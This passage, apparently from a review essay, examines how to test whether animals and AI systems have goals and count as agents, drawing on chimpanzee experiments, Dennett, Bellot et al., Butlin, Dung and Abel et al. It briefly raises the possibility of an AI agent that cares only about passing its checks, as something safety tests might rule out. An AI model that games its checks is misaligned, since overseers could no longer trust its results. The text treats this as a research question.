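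Human adults can look just as confused. In another puzzle, the subject uses a stick to push a treat out of a tube without letting it drop through a hole. When researchers turned the tube so that the hole was harmless, a chimpanzee called Megan still pushed from the end farther from the treat, as if to avoid the hole, in 39 of 40 trials. The researchers concluded that she did not understand how the hole worked. But students given tubes with harmless holes also pushed from the far end in 36 of 40 trials in which the treat was nearer one end. This was the shortest way to get the treat out. The students did understand how the hole worked, since they had avoided every working one.

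A subject that carries on after a change may therefore have failed for several reasons, and each needs its own check.

| Reason for failing | How to check | What happens if that was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Test others after less training | The less practised subjects pass |
| Missing skill | Offer an easier way to do the same thing | The subject takes it |
| Unnoticed change | Make the change more obvious | The subject adjusts |
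| No such goal | Do all of the above | The subject still fails |

A habit may have begun as the pursuit of a goal, as with the rats at the lever. A competing goal can also cause a failure, which may be why some language models stopped measuring blocks early.

Researchers could explain away any failure with enough excuses, so they should list the possible excuses before the experiment and test each one. This could take years for a wasp, but researchers can run the checks on identical copies of an AI system, so they have less reason to leave its failures unexplained.

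Daniel Povinelli, whose group tested Megan, doubts that better experiments of the usual kind will be enough. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), he argues that the field is stuck on problems it largely refuses to acknowledge. One, described by Povinelli and Henley (2020), is that researchers assume a new task is familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet unfamiliar enough to require reasoning, but have no principle for finding that balance. Critics can therefore attribute the success of the ball-moving bumblebees to what was familiar, while defenders can attribute the failures to what was new. Varying the bees' prior experience, with a separate group for each piece of it, would at least show which pieces they need.

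### Whether behaviour is enough

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal if assuming so helps to predict or explain what it does. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We can also predict a machine from the physics of its parts or from what it was built to do, but for some systems those methods are too laborious. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) gives the example of a chess program, which is easier to predict if we assume that it wants to capture the queen. Assuming that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right doesn't help, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.

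Judging goals by behaviour alone lets researchers apply the same standard to wasps and software. Opponents think a goal must be something inside the system that causes its behaviour. Otherwise, they argue, a goal is only a convenient description, and two incompatible descriptions may explain the behaviour equally well.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an observer may be unable to predict an agent's choice in a new environment, even under very favourable assumptions. The paper assumes that the observer knows what the agent wants and has seen the results of everything it can do in one environment. It also assumes that the agent has correct beliefs about those results and always chooses what it believes is best.

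Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, and their recovery may depend on their blood pressure. Suppose everyone also starts taking a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at a level that only two of the five types had before. The AI has never seen how the other three types respond at that level, so its choice depends on what it believes about them. The table shows two sets of beliefs that fit everything it has seen.

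| | Recover with A | Recover with B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, under one set | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% | A |

In this simple case, B's worst possible result must beat A's best before the observer can be sure that the AI will reject A. At the new blood pressure, 40 per cent of all patients are known to recover with B, and 20 per cent with A. B's worst result is therefore 40 per cent, if none of the unseen 60 per cent recover, and A's best is 80 per cent, if all of them do. So the AI might choose either.

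The observer would do better if the new situation were more like those already observed. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients already had the blood pressure in question, and that the patients known to recover at that level made up 80 per cent of all patients with B and 40 per cent with A. Even if the other 10 per cent all recovered with A and none did with B, the recovery rate would be 50 per cent with A and 80 per cent with B, so the observer could rule out A.

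Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any choice. Prediction also gets harder when the observer does not know what the agent wants. If the AI has learned to pursue something that merely tends to go with recovery, its past behaviour rules out fewer choices. If the observer knows nothing about how closely the two are connected, past behaviour again rules out none.

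Inferring the goal itself from behaviour has a similar problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) cite an old result that any behaviour by a reinforcement learner is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. A wasp's behaviour is therefore also consistent with the wasp not caring what happens.

Bellot and colleagues show that data from several environments narrow the possibilities more than data from one. Under strong assumptions, an experimenter who can design the environments could even identify the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* lists these assumptions, which include an agent that sees everything, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Insects certainly don't meet them, and the paper says language-model agents are unlikely to.

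Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject both behavioural tests and looking inside the system as objective measures of goals. Their main objection to behavioural tests is that researchers can always describe a goal in finer detail, so they cannot test every version. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want cheese, that particular piece, or an end to its hunger. Adding a second mouse soon makes the calculations too large to carry out, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it thinks the other will do.

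Rajcic and Søgaard object to internal tests. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so what researchers learn from one may not apply to another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be pursuing cheese without representing cheese. To show how hard goals are to find, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but the classifier did no better than guessing.

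That experiment is weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so their raw weights are hard to compare. The fly and grid-world studies used activity instead and had more success.

The cheese problem is more serious, but researchers can reduce it by separating things that normally occur together. Adler did this with attractants that were useless to the bacterium, which ruled out food as a description of what it swims towards. Such experiments never produce a final description of a goal, but they show which descriptions are wrong. That is often enough for a safety test of an AI system, for instance to rule out that an agent cares only about passing its checks.

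Dennett judges claims about goals by how useful they are for predicting behaviour, and this standard could help decide whether internal evidence is worth having. Researchers could take systems that have behaved alike in every situation tested so far but differ inside, such as a planner and a learner with a successor representation. One team would predict what each system will do in a new situation from its past behaviour alone, and another would also use its internal activity. If the second team predicts better, anyone who accepts Dennett's standard has a good reason to look inside as well.

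### Whether agency is a threshold, a profile or a point of view

Researchers can agree on what a system does and how it works and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets two minimum conditions for agency. The system must have learned to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, and that learning must have been sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it favoured outputs because of what they made possible later.

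AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets only the first condition. It learned to label photographs, but its label for one photograph had no effect on which one came next. A program that learned to play Atari games from the score meets both conditions. A move that earns no points may lead to a position where points are available, and the program's learning rule gives that move some of the credit for them. A robot with a built-in route through a maze also makes moves that lead somewhere useful, but it has not learned them, so it fails.

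By these conditions, a bacterium is not an agent, and neither is a wasp that runs an entirely inherited routine. A mealworm that learned to turn left because turning left led to apple would be an agent. Butlin excludes language models trained only to predict the next word, because their outputs during training don't affect their next inputs. A language-model agent trained by reward on tasks with many steps would qualify.

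Butlin's account makes agency depend on history. Suppose somebody trains a network to copy every move of the Atari player. The two behave identically, so no behavioural experiment could tell them apart, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent because only its training depended on where its moves led. Butlin still counts the original as an agent after engineers switch off its learning, whereas Kenton and colleagues usually would not.

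Other accounts set a higher threshold. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that learners that use a model to search ahead may act for reasons, which is more than minimal agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the one essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently. That would exclude a learner that stores only how good each action has been.

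Dung prefers a profile with five dimensions:

| Dimension | What raises the score | Where the bacterium stands |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states, and at a higher level choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes | Low |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Low |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's help | Present |
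| Planning | Learning that one step makes another possible, and planning further ahead | None |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | None |

A chatbot that only answers questions may do well on planning but poorly on autonomy and efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and a person has to act on what it writes. Giving it tools and letting it run in a loop raises its efficacy without changing its weights. Dung also disputes Butlin's claim about acting for reasons, arguing that choosing an action by its predicted outcome is already part of goal-directedness. To act for a reason in the traditional sense, Dung argues, a system must probably be able to consider that reason and accept or reject it. No insect experiment comes close to testing for this ability.

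The case for a single threshold is that one property may explain all the others, as having a model would explain both devaluation and detours. The evidence so far fits a profile better. The crickets adjusted to the value of water, though they had no action of their own to learn about, and the ants found new routes to a target that nobody has shown they value. Lee and McShea found low persistence and high directness in the bacteria and the opposite in the person, though the tasks were very different. A fairer comparison would give many animals and programs the same set of tests. If scores on the different tests rose and fell together, a single underlying property would be a good explanation.

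Abel and colleagues think that no such comparison can give an answer that holds for every observer. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each of these depends on a choice the observer makes. A blind man's stick can count as part of him or as part of his surroundings. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of 20 degrees. These choices make up a reference frame, and Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent has no answer without one.

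They offer this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come. The argument is most convincing about where to draw an agent's boundary. When Huber's bees turned their honeycomb away from the glass, the colony changed course, though perhaps no single bee did. A language-model agent's goal may be in its written instructions, which are part of the agent if the boundary includes the prompt, but part of its surroundings if the boundary includes only the network.

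But a result that depends on a frame need not be arbitrary. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, and everyone who uses the same frame measures the same speed. Once researchers choose the individual bee as the subject and sugar as the candidate goal, whether she stops working for spoiled sugar is a matter of fact. They can also repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and goals. If the broken thermostat counts as an agent in only one frame and a planner does in nearly all of them, that difference is a finding about the two machines.
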